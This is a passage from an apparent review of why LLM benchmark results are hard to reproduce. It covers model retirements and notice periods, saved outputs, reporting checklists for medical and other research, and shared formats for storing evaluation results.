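OpenAI's recommended replacements have not lasted either. It told users of code-davinci-002 and the text-davinci models to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. When it retired that model in September 2026, it recommended gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini, but it is scheduled to shut down gpt-5-mini on December 11, less than eleven weeks after that retirement.

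### Other ways to reach a retired model

Microsoft sometimes keeps OpenAI's models available on Azure longer than OpenAI does. Researchers with Azure access had five extra months to use gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and -0613. In July 2025, Microsoft still offered -1106 and -0125 and planned to retire them no earlier than September 1, 2025. But by June 2026, months before OpenAI's shutdowns, Microsoft no longer listed any GPT-3.5 model in its schedule.

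Microsoft's and OpenAI's retirement dates also differ for newer models. According to the June 2026 schedule, Microsoft will retire GPT-5 on February 6, 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI. The same schedule listed October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, eight weeks before OpenAI's date.

OpenAI also offers continued access to retired models "in some cases" through dedicated capacity (machines reserved for one customer). Customers have to ask the sales team, and the policy does not list the eligible models or the price. There is no public sign that it covers GPT-3.5. Even if it does, the expense would be hard to justify for a few benchmark runs.

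### Current notice periods

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared the notice periods that five companies' documentation stated in late October 2026:

| Company | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, about two weeks for previews |
| Mistral AI | Six months for generally available models, one month for others |
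| Anthropic | 60 days |
| Together AI (hosts other developers' models) | Two to three weeks, or three days if it redirects requests to another model |
| Google | None for stable models, two weeks for previews |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3, which it will shut down on December 11, 2026. For GPT-4.1 it gave three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, without explaining why. Mistral AI also gave one of its models three months instead of six. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a notice period or a stable model, so a company can change these policies by editing its documentation.

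Six months is enough time to rerun a known experiment, but researchers often don't try to reproduce a paper until later than that, as with the software engineering studies from 2024.

### New models without dated names

OpenAI seems to have stopped putting dates in the names of its main new models. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed the models that would remain after the announced shutdowns. GPT-5.5 had a dated snapshot, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but the three versions of GPT-5.6 had only undated names, such as gpt-5.6-sol.

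The same is true of GPT-6. In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed only one snapshot, under the undated name gpt-6-astra. In October, OpenAI used another undated name, gpt-6.1-sol, for a model.

An undated name may still refer to a fixed model. OpenAI calls gpt-6-astra a snapshot, and the number in gpt-6.1-sol distinguishes it from earlier releases. But if OpenAI updated either model under the same name, papers that used it would have the same problem as those that used the gpt-3.5-turbo alias. Other undated names are meant to refer to different models over time. For example, chat-latest points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI updated it on October 7, 2026.

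### What stored outputs make possible

After a model is retired, researchers can still study its old outputs if someone saved them. In the notation of the first section, the weights W and the serving system S are no longer available, so researchers cannot try a new prompt P or decoding setting D. But they can change the extraction rule E and re-mark the saved answers to the original questions.

| Task | With stored prompts and outputs | With the published score only |
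|---|---|---|
| Apply a different extraction rule | Yes | No |
| Correct the answer key or remove faulty questions | Yes | No |
| Compare individual answers with a newer model's | Yes | No |
| Measure variation between runs | Only if the archive has several runs | No |
| Try another prompt, order of examples or temperature | No | No |
| Ask new questions | No | No |

Comparing two models' answers question by question can make a small difference between them easier to detect. Suppose a retired model answered 350 of 500 questions correctly (70%) and a newer one answers 330 (66%). A team that knows only the two percentages and treats the questions as a random sample would calculate a standard error of about 2.9 points for the difference, so the four-point drop could easily be due to chance.

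With the stored answers, the team might find that 40 questions went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The standard error is then √(40 + 20 − 20²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.5 points. The drop is now 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The calculation is more precise because it leaves out the 440 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong.

Public archives of this kind exist for GPT-3.5. Stanford (2024) hosts the prompts, outputs and scores for each question from a test of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Stanford also has files from the same snapshot for a smaller set of safety questions. These files are dated September 10 and 11, 2024, just before OpenAI shut the snapshot down on September 13.

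Other outputs may survive only in private files. In October 2026, two years after gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and its long-context version were withdrawn, someone posted a public request for archived outputs, API logs and benchmark data from both models. The request still had no replies in mid-November.

Researchers also need their own copies of their prompts. OpenAI let customers save reusable prompts on its platform and refer to them from a script, but it scheduled that service to close on November 30, 2026, along with Evals, its platform for running benchmarks. A script that contains only a reference to a saved prompt is not enough to rebuild the experiment.

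### When a host withdraws open-weight models

Retirement can also affect researchers who use open-weight models through an API. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study, which used open models through a hosting company. From May 30 to June 11, 2026, he repeatedly asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt and measured how often they gave the same list.

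The host retired three of the 15 models named in the study on June 16 and seven more on July 15. When Sarkar queried the models again on August 17, only five were still available. Four of the eight models in his main results were gone, including Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had ranked second.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, and he used them to check whether consistent answers were also correct, which the original analysis had not covered. Many of the prompts contained explicit labels for their rules, so he could compare the outputs with those labels without querying any model. On average, the outputs included 86% of the labelled items. But about one in five of the items that models presented as copied from the prompt did not match any label.

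Sarkar could not determine why DeepSeek-V3.1 failed in all 27 recorded attempts. An earlier version of the study concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese company, were inaccessible for this task. He now suspects that a 60-second time limit in his own software caused the failures, but the host retired the model before he could test this, so he withdrew the conclusion. Running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 would not fully settle the question, because the response time also depended on the host's servers.

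When a closed model is withdrawn, even the original researchers may be unable to continue their work. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich (2024), who could no longer submit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Anyone could still inspect their data and code, but nobody could generate new answers from the model.

When a host stops serving a downloadable model, people who saved copies can still run it. Microsoft stopped hosting Llama 2 13B on June 30, 2025, for example, but anyone with the weights can still repeat Battle and Gollapudi's arithmetic tests. Even with the same weights, differences in software and hardware may change the results slightly.

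The cost of running a model depends mostly on its size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Gemma 3 12B take about 24 gigabytes of memory, and those of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, take about 1.3 terabytes. Most academic teams can't run the larger model unless they rent machines or use a compressed version.

### Audits that outlast the model

Audits of a model's behaviour may still have legal or commercial consequences after the model is retired. In New York City, employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. Facchini argues that such an audit of a hosted model can go out of date without any sign in the audit or the model's replies. Every notice period in the companies' policies is shorter than a year.

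To test how long an audit stays accurate, Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Only one of four models audited in September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later.

In both tests, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities more than other founders, by an average of 16,950 euros in 2025 and 12,966 euros in 2026. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts. Each test used 5,400 requests, so the fall is about 2.6 standard errors if the replies were independent.

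This is evidence that a dated OpenAI snapshot may have drifted. The 2025 and 2026 prompts were identical, and a third test, run five weeks after the 2026 one, gave a similar result of 0.38. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 2025 records do not show which model answered and Facchini ran the 2025 test only once. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring found no changes at OpenAI, but it ended too early to cover most of the year between the 2025 and 2026 tests.

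Facchini claims that audits expire without a sign, but a shutdown is hard to miss because requests to the model fail. OpenAI also lets software look up a model's planned shutdown date. The claim is stronger when a provider keeps a model's name but changes the model behind it. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but Facchini found that the model's responses did not show the change. An employer that did not read the changelog could keep relying on an audit of the older model.

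An audit's general finding may still hold for later models when its measurements do not. All the models Facchini tested favoured founders from elite universities, so an audit that reported only the direction of the bias would still have been right about their successors. But the form of the bias changed between DeepSeek's 2025 model and its 2026 successor. The gap among founders who received money fell from 30,435 euros to 9,403, so a new audit that measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Yet the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

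## Checklists for authors

Researchers need the saved answers to re-mark a retired model's work, and a record of the prompts and settings to rebuild an experiment. Since 2024, several groups have published checklists of what authors should report. Most work in medicine, where journals already use such lists for other kinds of research.

### Three checklists for medical studies

TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD, a 2015 standard for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. In *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2024) list 19 main items with 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. They used a shortened Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, usually over several rounds. They invited 56 people to rate 64 candidate items, and 26 completed the survey. The organizers and a panel of experts then settled the list in online meetings. The final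 version appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025, according to *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, an entry in the EQUATOR Network's registry of health research guidelines.

MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower and covers only how researchers choose, access, prompt and test a model. The original 2024 version was mainly for studies that used chatbots through a website. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extended it to APIs and to models that researchers run themselves. Six of the seven authors work in radiology departments, and the paper does not describe a survey or a vote. It justifies the items on prompts with a radiology example, in which a model gave substantially different outputs when told to "determine" a liver-imaging category rather than "calculate" it.

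REFINE is the longest of the three in practice, with 44 items on subjects from prompts to patient consent. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of voting by 54 experts from 16 countries. An item stayed if at least 75% wanted to keep it, with or without changes. One item requires authors to state what prevents exact reproduction, such as a closed model or updates to it.

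### Behavioural science and software engineering

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, introduces the GUIDE-LLM checklist. The paper's 81 authors describe the checklist as based on consensus. It has 14 core items, which are the minimum to report, and eight optional ones. The core items include the exact prompts, any system-wide instructions, and whether the model retained earlier exchanges.

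In software engineering, Baltes and colleagues, including Angermeir, wrote broad guidelines after discussions among experts at a 2024 meeting. Korn and colleagues instead used their survey of conference reviewers to write a January 2026 guideline on prompts. They tested which practices reviewers rated significantly more important than others and sorted 11 practices into three groups. Authors "must" follow seven, such as giving the exact model version, "should" follow three and "may" follow one. The guideline omits temperature because the survey had no question about it, although five respondents added that authors should report such settings.

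Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a standard that concentrates on variation between runs. Instead of choosing a number of runs in advance, researchers repeat the benchmark until the 95% confidence interval for the average score is narrow enough. If s is the standard deviation between runs and w is the width they want, they need roughly

N = (2 × 1.96 × s / w)²

runs. In Ortin's example, an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, averaged 82.4% on a set of programming problems, with a standard deviation of 2.04 points. For an interval one point wide, the formula gives 64 runs, and Ortin's procedure stopped after 67. The temperature was 2.0, which Ortin chose to make the variation easy to see.

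The standard requires both the interval and a measure of variation between runs, such as the standard deviation. Both are useful for reproduction because the interval shows how precisely the average is known, while the standard deviation shows how much single runs vary. The interval for Qwen's average was 81.9% to 82.9%, but about 95% of single runs should fall within four points of the average. A second team that ran the benchmark once could therefore easily score 79% or 86% with nothing changed.

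### Whether journals and conferences enforce them

Journals often include the original TRIPOD in their instructions to authors. Gallifant and colleagues urged editors to go further with TRIPOD-LLM and enforce it during submission and peer review. None of TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM and REFINE reports that any journal rejects papers for ignoring its checklist. The lead author of MI-CLEAR-LLM edits the Korean Journal of Radiology, which published it, but publication does not oblige the journal's other authors to follow it. The software engineering guidelines are also proposals. Korn and colleagues suggest that conferences build theirs into review forms.

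Some AI conferences enforce checklists, but with more general questions. In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, told authors it would reject any paper submitted without its checklist. Authors had to state whether they had disclosed everything needed to reproduce their main results, and NeurIPS instructed them in the accompanying guidance to give the version of any existing model, dataset or code they used. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers the experimental setup and whether a score comes from one run or several. Neither checklist has a separate question about the exact prompt or the dated snapshot, so an author could answer every question truthfully and still describe the model and prompt only as "GPT-3.5, 5-shot".

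### What each checklist requires

The table compares the checklists on ten details that matter for a few-shot score. "Partly" means the wording covers only some of the detail or applies only in some cases. "No" means the checklist has no specific item for the detail. The TRIPOD-LLM column follows the 2024 preprint, and "prompt guideline" refers to the January 2026 guideline.

| Detail | GUIDE-LLM | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM | REFINE | Prompt guideline | SafeLLM4SE |
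|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| System prompt | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Example selection | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Snapshot | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Access date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Access route | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Decoding settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
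| Number of runs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer extraction | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Raw outputs | Optional | No | No | Partly | No | No |

None of these three guidelines strictly requires the full text of every prompt. TRIPOD-LLM requires only details of how researchers designed their prompts. MI-CLEAR-LLM requires text that a reader can copy and paste, but only for representative prompts, with a complete record "if feasible". The prompt guideline requires the exact words but lets authors shorten them to a template. Korn and colleagues did this themselves with a few-shot prompt they used to select papers for their review. The printed version replaces the four solved examples with a placeholder, though the team shares its data and code separately.

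Rebuilding a few-shot prompt requires its examples as well as its template, and no checklist fully covers how researchers chose the examples. One complete prompt is enough if every question uses the same examples, but not if a script draws new ones for each question.

Most checklists require a model "version" without saying how precise it must be. The instructions for *REFINE* list both "5" and "GPT-5-2025-08-07" as acceptable identifiers. The prompt guideline is stricter, but its example of a precise version, "GPT-4 2024-08-06", appears to be a mistake for GPT-4o, which had a snapshot from that date.

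The most serious gap is in raw outputs. GUIDE-LLM lists conversation transcripts as optional, and REFINE requires only examples of how outputs differed. According to Korn and colleagues, the guidelines by Baltes and colleagues do recommend sharing logs of exchanges with a model.

### The same experiment reported twice

Suppose a team tests GPT-3.5 on the hotel reviews from the first section. Papers often report such an experiment like this:

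> We evaluate GPT-3.5 on hotel-review sentiment in a 5-shot setting. It reaches 91.2% accuracy.

This description fits at least eight models and, with 100 reviews to choose examples from, more than nine billion prompts for each possible template. A complete entry, with invented details, could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 from OpenAI, called by this name and not by the alias |
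| Access | OpenAI's API for chat models, through version 1.13.3 of its Python library, with a separate request for each review |
| Dates | March 11 and 12, 2024 |
| System prompt | None |
| Prompt | One user message per review. The file prompts.jsonl contains all 500 in full |
| Examples | Training reviews 12, 85, 3, 41 and 60, in that order, for every question. A script drew them once at random from 100, with random seed 7. Three are negative and two positive |
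| Prompt development | We compared three templates on 50 other reviews and kept the most accurate. The file templates.txt contains all three |
| Settings | Temperature 0, top-p 1 (no unlikely tokens excluded), at most 5 output tokens, API seed 1, all other settings at their defaults |
| Runs | Five runs on the same 500 test reviews: 91.2%, 91.0%, 91.4%, 91.2% and 91.2%. The mean is 91.2% and the standard deviation 0.14 points |
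| Answer extraction | The script score.py puts each reply in lower case and removes spaces and punctuation from both ends. It accepts only "positive" or "negative" and marks the other 4 of the 2,500 replies wrong |
| Raw outputs | The file outputs.jsonl contains all 2,500 replies, with the time and system fingerprint of each |
| Availability | All files are in a public archive with a permanent identifier |

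OpenAI has since retired this snapshot, but a second team could still compare the saved replies with another model's or score them by a more lenient rule, neither of which would be possible with the short version.

### Whether authors comply

Park and colleagues cite the first full review of adherence to MI-CLEAR-LLM as evidence of poor reporting. The review covered 159 studies from leading medical journals. All the studies named their model, but only 49% gave the wording of their prompts and 51% gave the dates of their queries. Just 15% clearly explained how they dealt with randomness in the outputs, and 13% reported whether any test data had been used to train the model or develop the prompts.

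The studies appeared between November 2022 and June 2024, before the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist came out in September 2024. The low percentages are therefore a reason to have a checklist, but they cannot show whether authors follow one.

A later review, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), examined 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024. It compared papers from before and after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared as a preprint on July 25, 2024.

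| Detail reported | 159 medical studies | Radiology, before | Radiology, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 97% | 27% | 29% |
| Date of access | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Full prompts | 49% | 52% | 30% |
| Number of attempts | 16% | 27% | 18% |
| Temperature or similar settings | Not counted | 14% | 19% |

The reviews probably differ so much in the first row because they counted different things. Suh and colleagues required the exact model version, whereas the earlier review seems to have accepted names such as "GPT-4".

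Among the radiology papers, the share that gave full prompts fell, and this was the only change in the table that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the fall was a shift to partial reporting, since the share that gave only sample prompts rose from 26% to 40%. At least some prompts were available in 77% of the earlier papers and 70% of the later ones.

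The comparison is a weak test of TRIPOD-LLM because the later period lasted only about five months. Many papers from that period must have been submitted to journals before the preprint appeared, and some other authors may not have heard of it. There is no sign that the checklist helped, but it had little time to have an effect. A fairer test would compare papers from journals that require a checklist with papers from similar journals that do not.

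No study has measured whether any of these checklists makes results easier to reproduce, and better reporting alone would not prove that it does. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the practical effect of their guideline. Mese and colleagues plan to compare reporting before and after journals endorse REFINE, but they do not mention repeating any experiments.

A direct test would need many repeated studies. Suppose second teams could reproduce 20% of papers without a checklist and 40% of papers with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about

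(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

papers in each group. Angermeir and colleagues began with 85 papers and got the code of five to run.

### Which failures disclosure would have prevented

Disclosure would have settled several of the disputes in earlier sections. Battle and Gollapudi could have seen from Meta's exact prompt whether Meta had let Llama 2 reason before answering. But Meta published its score in a technical report, which journals' rules do not cover. In the MetaRAG case, the second team would have known from a snapshot name whether it was using the same version of GPT-3.5. The original team would also have had to supply the missing prompts for its baselines.

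The dispute over Boolean queries shows why reproducing a result can take more than the exact prompt. The original team printed its prompts but did not fully explain how it replaced malformed queries and chose seed studies. GUIDE-LLM has a core item on filtering outputs, and REFINE requires authors to explain how they selected the final output, including any rules for rejecting others. A full answer to either would have explained how the team handled malformed queries. The choice of seed studies is harder to classify because it concerns what went into the prompt, so an author could overlook it when filling in either checklist.

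Disclosure can't restore a retired model, but naming the snapshot lets readers know that the model has changed. The study of regular expressions named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the team that repeated the study used a later version.

Authors also cannot report a change they do not know about. A team that used Claude Sonnet 4 on August 31, 2025 could have filled in every checklist item correctly without knowing that Anthropic was sending some requests to the wrong servers. The access date became useful at least two weeks later, when Anthropic published the dates of the fault and readers could check whether an experiment fell within them. If a provider never discloses a change, the access date is useful only when someone else was monitoring the model at the time.

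Ortin's own completed form has this weakness. It lists one of the two models as gemini-3.1-flash-lite, an undated name, and gives the version as the online API "as available on that date". The entry is honest and meets the standard, but a reader in 2027 won't be able to tell whether the name still refers to the same model.

### Burden and box-ticking

The most common complaint about checklists is the work they create. A radiologist testing a chatbot could reasonably use TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM or REFINE, and if one journal rejects the paper, the next might ask for a different checklist. Five of the seven people who wrote MI-CLEAR-LLM also contributed to REFINE, so the overlap is not due to rival groups being unaware of each other's work. Mese and colleagues present REFINE as a complement to the other checklists, but researchers still have several to deal with.

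Checklists also tend to grow when experts vote on what to include. REFINE began with 39 items, and every item put to a vote reached the threshold for keeping it. The panel added nine more, and the organizers merged some to bring the total down to 44. Each item is easy to defend by itself, and the panelists who vote to keep it don't have to fill in the checklist for every future paper.

Some of this work doesn't help with reproduction. Under the prompt guideline, authors must justify their wording, though only 55% of the surveyed reviewers considered justifying it essential. A justification may help readers judge a study, but a second team can run a prompt without knowing why its authors chose it.

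Recording the details that a second team does need takes less work than the length of the forms suggests. The script for an experiment already contains the model name, prompt, settings and extraction rule, and it can save each reply with the time it arrived. The 2,500 replies in the hotel-review example, with their prompts, would take up a few megabytes at most. Authors can put these details in an archive, so conference page limits are not a good reason to leave them out. The work is harder for systems that assemble prompts as they run, and for studies with private data such as patient records, where authors may have to withhold the prompts and outputs.

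The other objection is that authors will tick boxes without changing what they do. The wording of some items makes this easy. TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to give "details of the availability of the code", and a statement that the code is unavailable meets that requirement. Gallifant and colleagues say that their checklist does not measure a study's quality.

A truthful "no" still saves other researchers from searching for files that do not exist. REFINE makes false answers easier to catch, since authors must say where in the paper each item appears. But reviewers have to look, and experience with ACM badges suggests that even a dedicated review misses problems. Editors could avoid some of these problems by requiring the prompts and outputs themselves, ideally in a format that software can check, instead of a statement that they exist.

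## Shared formats and official guidance for benchmark results

Every Eval Ever, available since early 2026, is a format of this kind. It stores each evaluation as a JSON file, a text file of named fields that software can read and check. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public database that uses it. By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, taken from leaderboards, papers and the logs of evaluation harnesses.

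### What a record contains

The hotel-review experiment from the previous section could have this record, with some optional fields left out:

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "hotel-reviews/openai/gpt-3.5-turbo-0125/1780272000",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "1710115200",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780272000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
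    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "custom", "version": "1.0" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125",
    "id": "openai/gpt-3.5-turbo-0125",
    "inference_platform": "openai"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "hotel_sentiment",
    "source_data": { "dataset_name": "hotel-reviews", "source_type": "other" },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.912 },
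    "metric_config": {
      "score_type": "continuous", "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1,
      "lower_is_better": false
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {
        "temperature": 0, "top_p": 1, "max_tokens": 5,
        "prompt_template": "Decide whether each hotel review is positive or negative. {examples} Review: {review} Sentiment:"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Contributors may leave several of these fields empty:

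| Field | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version, evaluation_id | Version of the format and a name for the run | Yes |
| retrieved_timestamp | When someone created the record | Yes |
| evaluation_timestamp | When the test took place | No |
| source_metadata | Who reported the result, and their relationship to the model's developer | Yes |
| eval_library | Evaluation harness and its version | Yes |
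| model_info | Model identifier | Yes |
| inference_platform or inference_engine | The service or software that ran the model | No |
| evaluation_name, source_data, metric_config, score_details | Benchmark, dataset, meaning of the score and the score itself | Yes |
| generation_config | Prompt template, temperature and other settings | No |
| detailed_evaluation_results | Link to a file of answers to individual questions | No |

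The required date is of little use for a hosted model. If someone copies a 2023 score from a paper into the database in 2026, the record must include the 2026 date but need not include the date of the experiment. A reader would need the experiment's date to work out which snapshot the model's alias pointed to.

In *Every Eval Ever*, the EvalEval Coalition tells contributors to its database to enter the exact model name used by the API, whether or not it contains a date. Results copied from papers often have vaguer names. The database has 575 results under "GPT-3.5" and 475 under "GPT-3.5-Turbo". Logs can contain more precise names. The software that converts logs from Inspect AI, a British government evaluation harness, can look up the model name in the API's replies. In one example, it replaces gpt-4o-mini with gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18.

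The harness field lets readers see when two scores come from different software. The database keeps both 63.7 and 48.8 as MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B because they came from different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues list the field as required, but also describe a case where the database accepts a record without it and issues a warning. Reviewers of the format disagreed about what to enter when no standard harness applies. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one suggests "custom" and another prefers "unknown". A team trying to reproduce the score could ask for custom code, but would not know where to start with an unknown harness.

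The format's main weakness for few-shot prompting is that it has no separate field for the solved examples. The converter for EleutherAI's harness puts the number of examples in a free-form field. A prompt template with a placeholder for the examples, like the one in the record above, does not show which examples the researchers used or in what order.

The fields that define the score also help readers avoid comparing numbers that were calculated differently. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. For the same predictions from Llama 2 7B, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 when N counts tokens and 8.79 when it counts words.

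Answers to individual questions go in a separate, optional file. An entry for one hotel review could contain:

```
{
  "sample_id": "17",
  "interaction_type": "single_turn",
  "input": { "raw": "I would not stay here again.", "reference": "negative" },
  "output": { "raw": "Negative." },
  "answer_attribution": [{ "source": "output.raw", "extracted_value": "negative" }],
  "evaluation": { "score": 1.0, "is_correct": true }
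}
```

The entry records the model's reply separately from the extracted answer, so a reader can tell whether an error came from the model or the extraction rule. But the full prompt is optional, and the input can be just the question, as it is here and in the project's own sample. Even this file may therefore lack the examples that were in the prompt.

A program checks each submission for missing fields and wrong data types, but it cannot check whether an entry is precise enough to repeat the experiment. For example, the two-sentence report in the previous section could pass with "unknown" entered as the harness. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements low because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results.

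Over 98% of the results in the database do not identify the service that ran the model. This figure mostly reflects one source, since 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers. When the team gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, on average 27% of a format's results identified the service and 23% reported the temperature.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public website that takes these records and shows readers what is missing. They chose what to check by reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 10 people who run or use evaluations. The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. (These figures come from the paper's summary. Its main text gives 12 interviews and 101,955 results.)

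Software compiles Evaluation Cards, so they do not depend on authors filling in a form, as the checklists in the previous section do. The software combines the Every Eval Ever records with model catalogues and automatically written benchmark descriptions. It also traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions of the MATH-500 test, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

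The site attaches four signals to the results. They cover reproducibility, completeness of documentation, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree. The reproducibility signal applies to each combination of model, benchmark and metric. Let F be the set of settings that the record must contain:

F = {temperature, maximum output length} for an ordinary test

F = {temperature, maximum output length, harness, plan, limits} for a test of an agent

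A result passes if every setting in F has a value. Of 50,461 combinations, 1,763 (3.5%) passed. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No test of an agent passed, because none of the records gave the plan or the limits.

An ordinary result can pass with no record of its prompt, harness or dated snapshot, so even a 3.5% pass rate may overstate how many results a second team could repeat. The paper mentions the prompt template as an input to the signal but leaves it out of the required settings. The site's plain-language view describes a failure as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," which would be wrong for a result with a published prompt but no recorded temperature.

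The original researchers may have reported some of the missing settings in appendices or on web pages that the collecting software did not read. Korn and colleagues found a temperature in 46% of software engineering papers, while only 6.1% of the combinations here have one, though the two samples are very different. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting, not to their platform. Checking a random sample of records against the original reports would test this.

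Developers' own reports left out the most settings. The site had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' records contained none of the required settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

The site also needs a rule for when two names refer to the same model. Reuel and colleagues treat "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one name. But until June 2023, the alias gpt-4 pointed to the March snapshot, which did much better than gpt-4-0613 on Chen and colleagues' prime-number test. Merging the names makes results easier to find but can hide why those results differ.

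*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a proposal with a very similar name, came out seven months earlier. It proposes a short summary for developers to fill in when they release a model. The summary lists the languages and types of input tested, then each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting strategy. The sample card for OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model, gives a GSM8K score of 85.1 with the strategy "8-Shot CoT" (chain of thought). The card helps a reader choose a model, but "8-Shot CoT" leaves the same choices unspecified as "5-shot" did in the first section.

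### The case for releasing individual responses

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-Level Benchmark Data*, that average scores are not enough to evaluate AI. OpenEval, a public archive, holds about 10 million responses to individual benchmark questions. Researchers can use such responses to re-mark a retired model's answers, compare them with a newer model's, or discover that a published score was misleading.

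Batzner and colleagues found two examples when they ran three open-weight models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with Stanford's published records. In one, the published replies from the Pythia model on a reasoning test were empty and had scored zero. When the team ran Pythia, it returned text and scored low but above zero. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that Pythia could not do the task. Anyone could find the empty replies in the archive without running the model, so this check would also work for a retired model.

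On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common. Both used the same HELM settings, but a change in data-processing software put the rows in a different order, so HELM selected different questions. Someone comparing only the two averages would have seen what looked like a repeat of the same test. On a third benchmark, WikiFact, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and the team attributes the mismatches to randomness in the models' answers.

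With responses from many models, researchers can also estimate how hard each question is. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does this with a formula such as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question when θ equals b and a 73% chance when θ is higher by 1. Suppose a retired model answered only half of a benchmark and a current model answered only the other half. If enough other models answered both halves, researchers can put all the questions on one scale and compare the two models. The comparison assumes that a single ability explains performance on all the questions. It also assumes that each question is equally hard under every prompt, which the experiments on prompt wording give reason to doubt.

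Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every evaluation in their database would cost about $221,000 at the prices of a mid-range model. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out costly tests of agents. Evaluations of retired hosted models could not be repeated at any price.

### The US draft and the international guide

Government bodies have also begun to publish advice on running benchmarks. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31.

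NIST does not appear to have published a final version of its draft. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and still listed it as an initial public draft in July 2026.

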